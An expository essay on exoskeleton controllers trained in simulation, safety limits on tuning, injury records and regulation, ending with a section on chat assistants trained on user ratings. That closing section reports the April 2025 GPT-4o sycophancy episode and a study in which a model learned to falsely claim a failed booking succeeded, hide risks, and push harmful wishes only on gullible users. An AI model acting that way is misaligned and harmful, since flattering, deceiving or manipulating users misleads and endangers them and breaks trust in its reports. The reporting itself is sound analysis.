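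## Controllers trained on simulated walkers

People with impaired walking can rarely manage the hours that a search for good exoskeleton settings takes, so *Exo-plore* (Leem, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moved the search into a computer simulation. A simulated person can walk for weeks without a break, and no one gets hurt if a setting is bad.

### A body and a device that train together

The simulated walker is a skeleton of rigid bones moved by model muscles (26 to 208 in the projects below). A neural network, the human policy, reads the state of the body many times a second and sets how strongly each muscle contracts. A separate network, the exoskeleton policy, sets the exoskeleton's motor torque. It reads only what a real device can measure, such as the angle and turning speed of the hips, because researchers later copy this network, without the simulated walker, onto the real exoskeleton.

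Both networks train by reinforcement learning. They try actions, a formula scores the results, and an algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. The aim is to maximize the expected total score:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the score, or reward, at time step $t$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The human policy usually earns reward for following a recorded human gait with little muscle activity. The exoskeleton policy earns reward for reducing muscle activity or for pushing the leg in the direction it is already moving.

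Training the exoskeleton and human policies at the same time can be unstable. If the exoskeleton policy learns to push at the right moment, the human policy may change its stride to use the push. The push then comes too late, so the exoskeleton policy has to change too. The torque can oscillate, or the two policies can settle into a poor equilibrium that neither can improve by making a small change alone, much like those in the cursor games.

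### The 2024 result and the dispute about it

In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated walker and the controller for its hip exoskeleton at the same time. The walker copied ten seconds of one person's recorded movement for each of three activities. Training took about eight hours on one graphics card. To prepare the controller for other bodies and imperfect hardware, the researchers used domain randomization, randomly varying the walker's muscle strength and the device's mass, friction and sensor delay.

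Luo and colleagues then ran the controller on a real 3.2-kilogram exoskeleton without tuning it to anyone. Eight able-bodied people each walked, ran and climbed stairs in five-minute trials. They used 24.3% less energy walking, 13.1% less running and 15.4% less climbing stairs than they did without the device. The researchers believed these were the largest savings from any portable hip exoskeleton.

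In April 2026, ten other researchers, including Collins and De Groote, questioned the result in *Experiment-free learning of exoskeleton assistance remains an unsolved problem*. They argued that the reported savings break physiological limits on the relationship between mechanical power and muscle energy use. They also objected that nobody can verify the algorithm, because Luo and colleagues released only an outline of the code, not a version that runs.

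The missing code makes the training hard to check but doesn't affect the breath measurements. The physiological objection is more serious. Muscles turn roughly a quarter of the energy they use into mechanical work, so a watt from a motor should save about four watts at most. This limit is approximate, because a device can also save energy by holding a load that muscles would otherwise hold without moving. Another laboratory could settle the question by measuring motor power and breath on the same device. Some of the critics, including Collins and Slade, helped develop the human-in-the-loop methods that simulation would replace, but whether their argument is right depends on the measurements.

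### Fitting the walker to human data

Leem and colleagues criticized the 2024 work for a different reason. Real users change their gait when a device starts to push, but a simulated walker that learns by copying recorded movement has little freedom to do so. Exo-plore gives the walker a target speed and step length, and the walker has to find its own leg movements.

The exoskeleton in Exo-plore follows a simple control law with two settings:

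$$\tau(t) = \kappa\,\bigl[\sin\theta_r(t-\Delta t) - \sin\theta_l(t-\Delta t)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta_r$ and $\theta_l$ are the right and left hip angles, $\kappa$ sets the strength of the torque, and $\Delta t$ sets its delay. The computer simulates many combinations of $\kappa$ and $\Delta t$, fits a smooth surface to the resulting energy use, and finds the surface's lowest point. Smoothing matters because the raw results contain many false minima caused by randomness in the simulation and training.

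To make the walker respond as people do, the researchers adjusted its energy formula until it preferred a realistic walking speed. They also penalized the walker whenever the device pushed against the leg's motion. In a published experiment with people walking at 4 kilometres an hour, lengthening the delay from 0.05 to 0.25 seconds had raised the helpful power by a factor of 1.88. In the simulation, the factor was 1.73. Without the penalty, the factor was 0.67, and when the walker was instead rewarded for receiving help, it was 1.04.

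The walker also reproduced most human joint angles and how energy use varies with speed, though its steps were too quick at low speeds. This agreement is encouraging, but it is partly a fit rather than a prediction, because the researchers designed the penalty to match human responses to assistance. The penalty is probably a convenient approximation, since people don't simply avoid resistance. In the knee exoskeleton experiment by Selinger and colleagues, a metronome held people at a step frequency with less resistance than the one that used the least energy, but they returned to the lowest-energy frequency when the metronome stopped.

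Leem and colleagues then weakened or shortened the model's muscles to imitate five walking disorders. In four of them, the best strength of assistance changed almost linearly with severity. They reason that toe-walking and waddling gaits are unstable, so a strong push could make them worse, while crouched walking and walking with a weak push-off are stable but tiring and benefit from more help. For the fifth disorder, foot drop, in which the toes catch the ground, the search produced no consistent result. These are useful hypotheses for a clinic to test, but nobody has walked with the settings, and Leem and colleagues say trials with people, including patients, are still needed.

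### Staged Multi-Agent Training

Yuan, Androwis and Zhou (2026), in *SMAT*, dealt with the instability by splitting the training into four stages. SMAT stands for Staged Multi-Agent Training, and the order imitates how a person might get used to a device:

| Stage | Network that learns | Torque limit per hip | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal gait | Human policy | No device | 320 million |
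| 2. Added mass | Human policy | 0 Nm | 160 million |
| 3. Timing of assistance | Exoskeleton policy | 6 Nm | 1.1 million |
| 4. Joint adaptation | Both | 25 Nm | 66 million |

In stage 3, the researchers froze the human policy so the exoskeleton policy had a fixed gait to learn from. They also stopped rewarding the walker for copying the recorded hip movement. Otherwise, the exoskeleton could have earned reward by making the hip match the recording, even if that meant resisting the muscles it was supposed to help.

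The reward in stage 4 shows why the earlier practice is needed. For each hip, its main part is:

$$r = 0.3\,u\omega - 0.15\,u^2 - 2\max(0,\,|u|-0.8)^2$$

Here $u$ is the torque as a fraction of the limit, and $\omega$ is the hip's turning speed on a scale from −1 to 1. An untrained controller's torque is unrelated to the movement, so $u\omega$ averages about zero and the other two terms only subtract. Random pushes also disturb the walker. The quickest improvement is therefore to stop pushing. When the researchers skipped stage 3, training got stuck near that solution, with a peak torque of only 0.14. If the torque already follows the movement, the first term makes pushing worthwhile. At full hip speed, the formula is highest at a torque of about 0.81, and the complete procedure reached 0.84.

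Skipping stage 4 had the opposite effect: the torque stayed at its limit for most of the stride and reversed abruptly, which could be unsafe on a real hip. These tests are good evidence that the stages help with this particular reward, but not that staging is always necessary, since Luo and colleagues trained everything together with a different reward.

### From the simulation to real hips

In the March 2026 study, five people without impairments wore the 5.94-kilogram exoskeleton on a treadmill in five-minute trials. The motors pushed almost entirely in the direction of the movement. But the main reported benefit, a 10.1% drop in hip muscle activity, came from the simulated walker, and the researchers did not measure anyone's energy use. The controller delivered 13.6 watts, compared with 9.9 to 11.6 watts at similar torque in an earlier experiment that used a simple delayed control law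 like the one in Exo-plore. However, people in the earlier experiment walked about 11% more slowly, and power rises with speed, so the comparison is weak.

The stage 4 reward relies heavily on mechanical power, which the ankle experiments showed to be an unreliable proxy for energy savings, so the breath measurements that came in August were an important test. Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*, recruited eight healthy adults with an average age of 27. After practicing for 5 minutes with the device unpowered and 10 with assistance, each person walked in six-minute trials. Wearing the unpowered device raised energy use by 13.1% compared with no device. Assistance cut energy use by 19.7% from that higher level, leaving it 9.1% lower than with no device.

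All eight people used less energy with the device than without it. The net saving is less certain for any one person, because two measurements of the same person without the device differed by 6.9% on average. The saving was physiologically plausible, at about 1.3 watts for each watt of helpful motor power. The result supports the claim that a controller trained in simulation can save people energy, but not the larger savings reported in 2024. The study is not fully independent of the 2024 work, because Xianlian Zhou is an author of both.

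In *UniExo* (September 2026), Yuan, Wolf and colleagues extended the method to walking, turning, running and walking backward. They trained a separate human policy for each activity, combined the four into one network, and then trained a single exoskeleton controller with it. In simulation, adapting the network and controller together made the controller push later in walking, by about 10% of the stride, and raised the share of its work that helped the movement from 83% to 94%. On the real device, the share was 96% for six people at four treadmill speeds. One of them also completed a route with all four activities five times, and the controller needed no signal indicating the activity.

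The tests on people were short, and only two of them measured energy use:

| Controller | People | Length of each trial | Energy use compared with no device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 8 per activity | 5 minutes | −24.3% walking, −13.1% running, −15.4% stairs |
| Exo-plore (Leem and colleagues) | None | None | Not tested |
| SMAT, March (Yuan and colleagues) | 5 | 5 minutes | Not measured |
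| SMAT, August (Yuan and colleagues) | 8 | 6 minutes | −9.1% |
| UniExo (Yuan and colleagues) | 6, one of them also on the mixed route | Not given | Not measured |

None of these trials included people with impairments, who are the main reason for using simulation. Hao Su, who led the 2024 project, said in University of Michigan Robotics' *simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons* that tests with older adults and people with neurological conditions were at an early stage.

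### Can a simulated walker replace a real one?

Slade and colleagues argued in 2024 that models could not yet predict human responses well enough to replace experiments. The August trial is good evidence against the strongest version of that view, because the researchers designed the controller without experiments on people and it worked on all eight participants. But a controller can work even if the simulation behind it predicts people badly. SMAT's controller measures the hip's movement and mostly pushes in the same direction, and users can learn to use such a predictable push even if their muscles respond differently from the simulated ones.

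There is less evidence that the predictions are accurate. The unpowered device made several of the simulated walker's hip muscles less active, but real wearers used 13.1% more energy with it. Both findings may be right, because some simulated lower-leg muscles worked harder, but nobody recorded the wearers' muscle activity to check. With assistance, the wearers' hips moved through 62 degrees instead of 44. Yuan and colleagues read this as a sign of co-adaptation, though the motors may simply have swung the legs further. In UniExo, one simulated thigh muscle was most active while the leg swung forward, whereas in people it is most active just after the foot lands.

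Errors of this kind matter more when a designer relies on the simulation to choose a setting for someone who can't test many alternatives. Simulations that calculate muscle forces from a recorded gait also tend to overestimate the best peak torque. *Why inverse simulations overestimate optimal ankle exoskeleton assistance* puts the best value in experiments at about 0.6 to 0.8 newton metres per kilogram.

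It is also unclear how much the simulation added, because no trial in the table compared its controller with a good hand-designed one or with human-in-the-loop tuning on the same device. The SMAT and UniExo papers describe their methods as co-adaptive, but the networks stop learning before anyone puts the device on. The torque responds to each wearer's movements, but the control rule is the same for everyone, and only the wearer continues to adapt.

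### Learning, fatigue and mistakes

Simulated users learn differently from people. At 50 training steps per second, stage 4 of SMAT is about 15 days of continuous walking, while novices in the 2021 training study needed about two hours to master a control law. The simulated walker also receives an exact score at every training step, whereas most people in the knee exoskeleton experiments needed guidance before they began to adapt. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their four stages, though inspired by human learning, are not a validated model of it.

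All this training produces a simulated expert, so the controller may push harder than a beginner would like. The model muscles also don't tire, because their force depends only on their length, speed and activation. An optimizer could therefore choose a setting that would exhaust one of a real walker's muscles, as long as the total effort stays low.

The simulated walkers stumble, and UniExo's walker trained on recordings joined end to end partly so that it would cope with sudden changes. When the researchers shoved it hard at the hips, it stayed upright in 69% of trials, compared with 44% for the walkers trained on one activity. But the reward doesn't include misjudged fatigue, distrust of the motor or dislike of how a strap feels, so the walker can't reproduce these reactions. The simulated users that train chat assistants similarly leave out some of the ways real people react.

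Longer trials with real people would reveal some of what the simulations leave out. In the August study, each person walked with assistance for about 22 minutes, including practice and a trial of another controller. By the standard of the 2021 study they were still beginners, so they might eventually save more than 9.1%.

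## Safety limits on what an exoskeleton may try

A search on a real person has to avoid dangerous settings from the first trial, unlike training in simulation, where the walker can fall thousands of times. The simplest way to do this is to restrict the settings the optimizer may choose.

In the supplement to their 2017 study, Zhang and colleagues capped peak torque at 1 newton metre per kilogram. Rise time had to stay between 10 and 40% of the stride, and fall time between 5 and 20%. The latest permitted peak time depended on the torque. Up to 0.75 newton metres per kilogram, the torque could peak as late as 55% of the stride. Above that, the limit moved earlier, reaching 50% at full torque. If it moved in a straight line, the latest peak time for a torque $T$ was:

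$$t_{\max} = 55 - 20\,(T - 0.75), \qquad 0.75 \le T \le 1$$

Poggensee and Collins say they limited the timing for comfort, and simple mechanics suggests what each limit prevents. The torque cap for a 70-kilogram person is 70 newton metres. If the cuff sits 30 centimetres above the ankle, that torque presses on the shin with about 230 newtons, roughly the weight of 24 kilograms. A stride lasts about 1.1 seconds, so the shortest rise time is about a tenth of a second, and a faster rise would feel like a jerk. A rise time above 40% of the stride would start the push while the foot was still settling onto the ground. A very short fall time would remove the support abruptly, while a very long one would keep pulling the toes down after they left the ground, which could trip the wearer. The toes leave the ground at around 60% of the stride, so the earlier peak at high torque gives the motor more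 time to release a strong push.

Suppose the optimizer proposes a peak torque of 1.10, a peak time of 54%, a rise time of 8% and a fall time of 12%. Clipping moves each value to the nearest permitted one. The torque becomes 1.00. At that torque the latest permitted peak time is 50%, so the peak moves to 50%. The rise time becomes 10% and the fall time stays the same. The computer could instead have kept the peak at 54% and lowered the torque to 0.80, which is also within the limits. The choice between these repairs affects what the optimizer learns.

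### Protection outside the optimizer

Limits on individual settings still allow some bad combinations. If torque peaks at 55% of the stride and has a fall time of 20%, it lasts until 75%, when the foot is swinging forward. In the 2021 training study, a separate part of the controller prevented this. Once the toe left the ground, the motor followed the ankle's movement and left enough slack that the cable applied no torque, whatever settings the optimizer had chosen.

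The cable is also flexible, which reduces the extra torque the ankle receives when the motor overshoots. If the link between motor and ankle adds 5 newton metres of torque for each degree of stretch, an overshoot of two degrees adds 10 newton metres. With a link ten times as stiff, the same error would add 100.

The motor's strength also limits torque. The portable exoskeleton from 2022 could apply at most 54 newton metres. For a 70-kilogram wearer, that is 0.77 newton metres per kilogram, so a software cap of 1 newton metre per kilogram would never take effect. For a 50-kilogram wearer, the same motor could reach 1.08, so the cap would hold it to 1.

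Participants in the training study could stop at any time, and one quit after five days because of discomfort. Poggensee and Collins sorted the new control laws in each generation by peak torque to make the changes between them less abrupt. If the order ran from weak to strong, people tried the strongest assistance in each generation last, when they had practiced most. For anyone still learning, this would make strong assistance look better than it was. That could explain part of the slow rise in peak torque, although fatigue would have had the opposite effect.

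Outer limits matter more when nobody has written the control law by hand. In the elbow exoskeleton experiment by Ma and colleagues, language models wrote the control programs, but a separate program checked every torque command. It limited both the size of the torque and how fast it could change:

$$|\tau_k| \le L, \qquad |\tau_k - \tau_{k-1}| \le r\,\Delta t_k$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the torque command at step $k$, $L$ is the largest torque allowed, $r$ is the fastest permitted change and $\Delta t_k$ is the time since the last command. If $r$ were 10 newton metres per second and a program tried to raise the torque from zero to 1.5 newton metres at once, the command would take 0.15 seconds to reach that value. If the program crashed, responded too slowly or let the elbow pass its angle limits, the outer program stopped calling it and tried to set the torque to zero.

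A torque can pass these checks and still not suit the situation. The program that kept assisting after the participant dropped his bag stayed within both limits. Zero torque isn't always safe either. A healthy walker can carry on without assistance, but someone with paralysed legs would collapse if the motors holding them up stopped producing torque.

### What the limits cost

The tuned peak times in the training study were near the edge of the permitted range, so the limit may have partly determined them. They averaged 54.3% of the stride and differed between people by less than 2% of the stride. The times at which the torque ended varied just as little. Poggensee and Collins interpret this agreement as a sign that the same timing suits everyone. The limit could also have produced the agreement in peak times, because it would have kept people whose true optima were 56% and 60% near 55%.

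The limits would probably have mattered more if the experiment had gone on and peak torque had kept rising towards the projected 1.02 newton metres per kilogram. Under the 2017 limits, a peak at 54.3% is possible only up to a torque of about 0.79. Beyond that, the peak would have to come one percentage point earlier for every extra 0.05 of torque. The projected torque is also slightly above the cap. An experienced user would have had to accept either less torque or an earlier peak because of a rule that had not restricted a beginner.

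Narrow limits can also exclude settings that people want for other reasons. *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (2026) describes a search over three settings for both energy use and comfort. One participant was most comfortable with the device switched off but used the least energy with hip torque near its maximum. A minimum level of assistance would have kept the search from finding the comfort result, as with slow walking in the 2017 study. It is unclear whether more torque would have saved more energy.

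Researchers can check whether a limit affects the result by widening the limit slightly and repeating the search with trained users. If the optimum moves with the limit, the designer's choice of limit partly determined the earlier result.

### Learning the limits during the search

A fixed range has to be safe for everyone, so it is usually too narrow for some people. Safe Bayesian optimization starts from a few settings known to be safe and widens the range as it collects measurements. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, developed a version that keeps safety separate from performance, and tested it on a small flying robot. For each safety requirement, the computer models an unknown function $g(p)$ that must not fall below zero. It tests a setting $p$ only if even a pessimistic estimate is safe:

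$$\mu(p) - \beta s(p) \ge 0$$

As before, $\mu$ is the prediction and $s$ its uncertainty. The number $\beta$ sets how cautious the search is.

An ankle exoskeleton might be required to keep the toes at least 10 millimetres above the ground as the foot swings. Suppose a torque of 0.5 gives 18 millimetres of clearance. The model predicts 16 at a torque of 0.6, with an uncertainty of 2, and 14 at a torque of 0.7, with an uncertainty of 4. If $\beta$ is 2, the pessimistic estimates are 12 and 6, so the computer may test 0.6 but not 0.7. The test at 0.6 gives 16 millimetres, as predicted, and cuts the uncertainty at 0.7 to 1.5. This raises the pessimistic estimate at 0.7 to 11, so the computer may now test that torque too.

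The computer tests the permitted setting with the most uncertain outcome, choosing only from those that could be the best or could extend the safe range. The search can't cross a band of dangerous settings, so it will never find a very good setting on the other side.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, every test in the search will be safe, but it depends on knowing in advance how sharply $g$ can change between neighbouring settings. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that engineers currently have no way to derive that number from realistic prior knowledge. With too low a number, the search can easily test unsafe settings, and with one much too high, it may get stuck at the start. Many applications replace the number with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that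 nobody can currently ensure that methods relying on such a number are safe in practice.

A search of this kind can still be more careful than an ordinary one, but it needs fixed limits. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) reports using a related method to tune nerve stimulation in patients, where the researchers also restricted the range beforehand. They warn that their method could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

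A weaker approach is to penalize bad outcomes instead of forbidding them. In *Combined Learning of Exoskeleton Mid-level Assistance Profiles and Low-level Control Parameters*, Hirt, Kamal and colleagues tuned a simulated knee exoskeleton and added a penalty whenever the walker's centre of mass dropped below 30 centimetres. The best settings cut energy use by 8.9%, but some settings tried during the search disturbed the gait. The walker has to fall before the optimizer learns that a setting causes falls, so this method belongs in simulation.

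### Avoiding what feels unsafe

*ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used the wearer's ratings to define which gaits to avoid. Three people without disabilities walked in Atalante, the exoskeleton from the first preference experiments, while the computer varied step length, step duration and two pelvis angles. Participants labelled each gait very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" meant the gait felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat it.

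ROIAL skips a gait only when even an optimistic estimate of its score, $\mu + 0.45s$, falls in the "very bad" category, while safe Bayesian optimization tests a setting only if a pessimistic estimate is acceptable. ROIAL may therefore test a gait that is predicted to be slightly too bad if the prediction is uncertain. The researchers accepted some bad gaits because they wanted to learn the wearer's opinion of the whole range, and because they had already designed all the candidate gaits to be stable.

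After 30 training trials, the model had covered less than 2% of the 1,750 possible gaits. In ten further trials, most of its predictions were within one category of the wearer's answer. These trials left out gaits that the model predicted would be very bad, so they couldn't show whether those gaits were actually bad. In simulation, a more cautious rule, $\mu - 0.45s$, led to fewer bad gaits and predicted preferences about as well as an unrestricted search. A cautious rule may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, at least for simulated users whose opinions never change.

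### When the wearer changes

Like the hip exosuit's model, the basic versions of both methods give old measurements as much weight as new ones, so they can treat a setting as safe after it has become unsafe. In the toe-clearance example, suppose the wearer tires after an hour and every setting gives 5 millimetres less clearance. A torque of 0.7 would then give 9 millimetres, which breaks the rule, but the model would still list it as safe.

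*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) showed that the standard method can fail in this way when a small drone's flying conditions change. The paper's version compares each new measurement with the prediction. If the gap is too large to be noise, the computer switches to a backup controller, discards the old data and starts again. The safety proof assumes that the computer detects every important change, that the setting in use at that moment doesn't cause a failure, and that the backup is always safe. These assumptions fit sudden, infrequent changes, but a person who tires slowly may never produce a gap large enough to trigger a restart.

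Another solution is to rely less on measurements as they age. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) do this in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* by subtracting the largest change that could have happened since the last update. If toe clearance can fall by at most 0.5 millimetres per trial, the pessimistic estimate of 11 millimetres at a torque of 0.7 drops to 9.5 after three trials. The setting is then off limits until new measurements show it is safe.

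In a simulated gas compressor station, the settings this method treated as safe included 73.9% fewer violations than the standard method's, but covered 40% less of the truly safe range. Using the method on an exoskeleton would also require knowing how fast a wearer's safe range can shrink, which is hard to know for a healthy person and harder for someone recovering from a stroke. Practice can widen the range while fatigue narrows it, so a rule cautious enough to allow for fatigue may hold back the wearer's learning.

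### Slips and reaction time

A setting that is safe in steady walking may be unsafe during a stumble. *Systematic Evaluation of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Parameters for Enhancing Gait Stability* (Tagliaferri and Kang, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight healthy young adults wearing hip exoskeletons each slipped 112 times on a treadmill while protected by an overhead harness. Just after each slip began, the exoskeleton pulled the slipping leg backward. The researchers varied the torque and its duration, which ranged from about 0.15 to 1.2 seconds, and measured how much the whole body rotated.

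The duration determined whether the assistance steadied people or made them less stable than they were without the exoskeleton. A cap on peak torque would therefore not have prevented the harmful cases. Each person's best combination reduced the range of body rotation by 25.7% on average compared with a control law that other researchers had tuned for energy use. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers apparently picked the best of the 25 combinations from the same trials they used for the comparison. The finding still makes it doubtful that a search for low energy use will also find settings that help in a slip.

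How quickly the exoskeleton responds also matters. Tagliaferri and Kang put the body's own balance response at about 120 milliseconds. Their exoskeleton started after 10 milliseconds, but the treadmill signalled the slip. Outdoors, the device would have to detect the slip itself. *A Personalized Dynamic Balance Evaluation Paradigm for Hip Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* (2026) notes that badly timed help can cancel the benefit. According to work cited in *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026), exoskeletons have to react faster than the body to improve standing balance, and more torque doesn't consistently help.

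The right to stop lets a wearer end an unpleasant trial, but only an automatic limit can act within a single step. With the shortest rise time that Zhang and colleagues allowed, the torque goes from zero to its peak in about 110 milliseconds, before the body's balance response begins. The wearer would need even longer to ask the experimenter to stop.

### Injuries with marketed devices

Most injury records come from medical exoskeletons that help people with paralysis stand and walk, so we can learn little from them about the risks of tuning. *Risk and adverse events related to lower-limb exoskeletons* (He, Eguren and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the publicly available reports of injuries and malfunctions that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects, because earlier studies had often overlooked risks.

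beudamed's *PSUR Report*, a more recent automated summary of the FDA's data, lists 12 injury reports for powered exoskeletons from July 2024 to June 2026, compared with 2 in the period before. It also lists one recall and no deaths. The rise in injury reports could reflect more devices in use or better reporting, and nobody can calculate an injury rate without knowing how many people used the devices.

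In one of the reports, described on the blog Failure First, a person's shinbone broke in September 2024 while a ReWalk exoskeleton was helping them stand up. Paralysis often weakens the leg bones and removes the pain that would warn of an overload. A torque that is harmless to the healthy volunteers in most tuning studies could therefore injure the people who need the device most.

Clinical evidence submitted to the FDA looks reassuring but can't rule out rare injuries. Innolitics (2023) summarizes the clearance of a Wandercraft exoskeleton, which was based on two studies with 21 people in total and records from 481 patients. There were 24 adverse events, mostly minor skin damage, and none was serious. If the researchers followed all 502 people equally well, a true serious injury rate of up to about 0.6% per person would still be consistent with seeing none.

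### What regulators require

In 2015 the FDA put powered exoskeletons in class II, its middle risk category, with special requirements for them. RAPS (2015) reported that the agency's main concerns were instability, falls, reactions to materials, battery failure and malfunction. The FDA's *TPLC* database defines powered exoskeletons as prescription devices worn over paralysed or weakened legs for medical purposes, so an exoskeleton sold to healthy hikers would not fit the definition.

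FDA slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, list tests of the peak torque at each joint, impact resistance, flammability and software. Manufacturers show they meet many of the requirements by following international standards. Wandercraft used IEC 60601 for electrical safety, IEC 62304 for software and ISO 10993 for materials that touch the skin. Two other standards cover robots more directly, IEC 80601-2-78 for medical robots used in rehabilitation and ISO 13482 for personal care robots, including worn ones.

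When a device keeps tuning itself, it can be unclear what the regulator has cleared. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Changes within the plan need no new application.

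Fixed limits make such a plan easier to write. If a search can change only four numbers within a tested range, the device arguably stays the same while its settings vary. Testers can try every combination of the highest and lowest values, 16 in all, and some points in between. They can't test a controller that rewrites its own program this way, as in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, so the safety case would have to rely much more on the outer torque and speed limits.

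### Harm that builds up slowly

Torque limits protect against sudden harm, such as a jerk or an overloaded joint, much better than against damage that builds up over thousands of acceptable steps. During the 64-minute search in the 2017 study, each leg took about 3,500 strides. Cuff pressure that is harmless for one stride may break the skin by the end of the search, and a setting that shifts work from the calf to the hip may cause pain only after weeks.

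The O&P EDGE, a trade magazine, reports that a 2017 review of exoskeleton risks named long-term harm as a subject for further study, alongside falls, fractures and skin damage. An example clinical test in the FDA slides had three 90-minute sessions a week for eight weeks. Its 36 hours were four times as much walking as in the 2021 training study, and the test recorded bruising and skin damage. Eight weeks is still short for detecting joint wear or a gradual loss of strength.

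A designer can limit daily use as well as torque, for example by capping the minutes of use and raising the cap only after checking the wearer's skin and strength. These checks have to continue after the settings have converged, because the final settings may still slightly overload the wearer every day.

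## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Slow harm is also hard to limit in chat assistants, which have no torque to cap. Developers train them partly on users' ratings, but a user may approve of a reply because it is accurate or flattering. Training that rewards approval in both cases encourages sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as making replies look better to the people judging them instead of improving them.

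### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update. During training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

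The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each signal, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a correcting reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the correcting reply scores higher, 0.64 to 0.56. If they make up 40% and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58.

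The new version of ChatGPT flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on that result. The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it largely repeated the kind of measurement used as a reward in training. An engineer would make the same mistake by tuning an exoskeleton for motor power and then checking the result by measuring motor power.

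By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases, let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and give more weight to expert testers. It also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

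### How a small preference grows

Raters don't need a strong taste for flattery to produce a sycophantic model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual training objective, which rewards replies that people prefer but penalizes the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result is:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

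Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, $r$ is the reward learned from people's choices, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training favors replies with higher reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the assistant can either agree or correct it. If raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, the standard model of such choices gives that reply a reward advantage of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. An assistant that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree about 40% of the time after training with $\beta$ at 5, and 65% after stronger training with $\beta$ at 10. If it was confident enough to agree only 1% of the time before training, the stronger training raises that to 7%.

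Whether real raters have such a bias depends on who they are and what they are rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human choices between replies. In the collection with the largest gap, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In the collection with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest where the user was right, so much of it was harmless.

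When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, however, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. Raters in a collection designed to include diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. The Chatbot Arena result matters because its voters were ordinary users judging replies to their own questions, which is closer to how ChatGPT collects ratings.

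Replacing people with automated judges doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they were likely to favour sycophancy. They trained one small model on each set of rules and another on its opposite. The models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference was modest but in the same direction for all 20 values.

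### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what could happen if a developer kept training on ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked with users simulated by another language model, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained on the results. The rounds continued until the ratings levelled off. The experiment used 128,000 opening prompts across four settings:

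| Setting | What earned approval from simulated users | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
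| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way, which is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of such users to 2%. The background information for these users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The results were similar when the background information did not say outright that the 2% were gullible.

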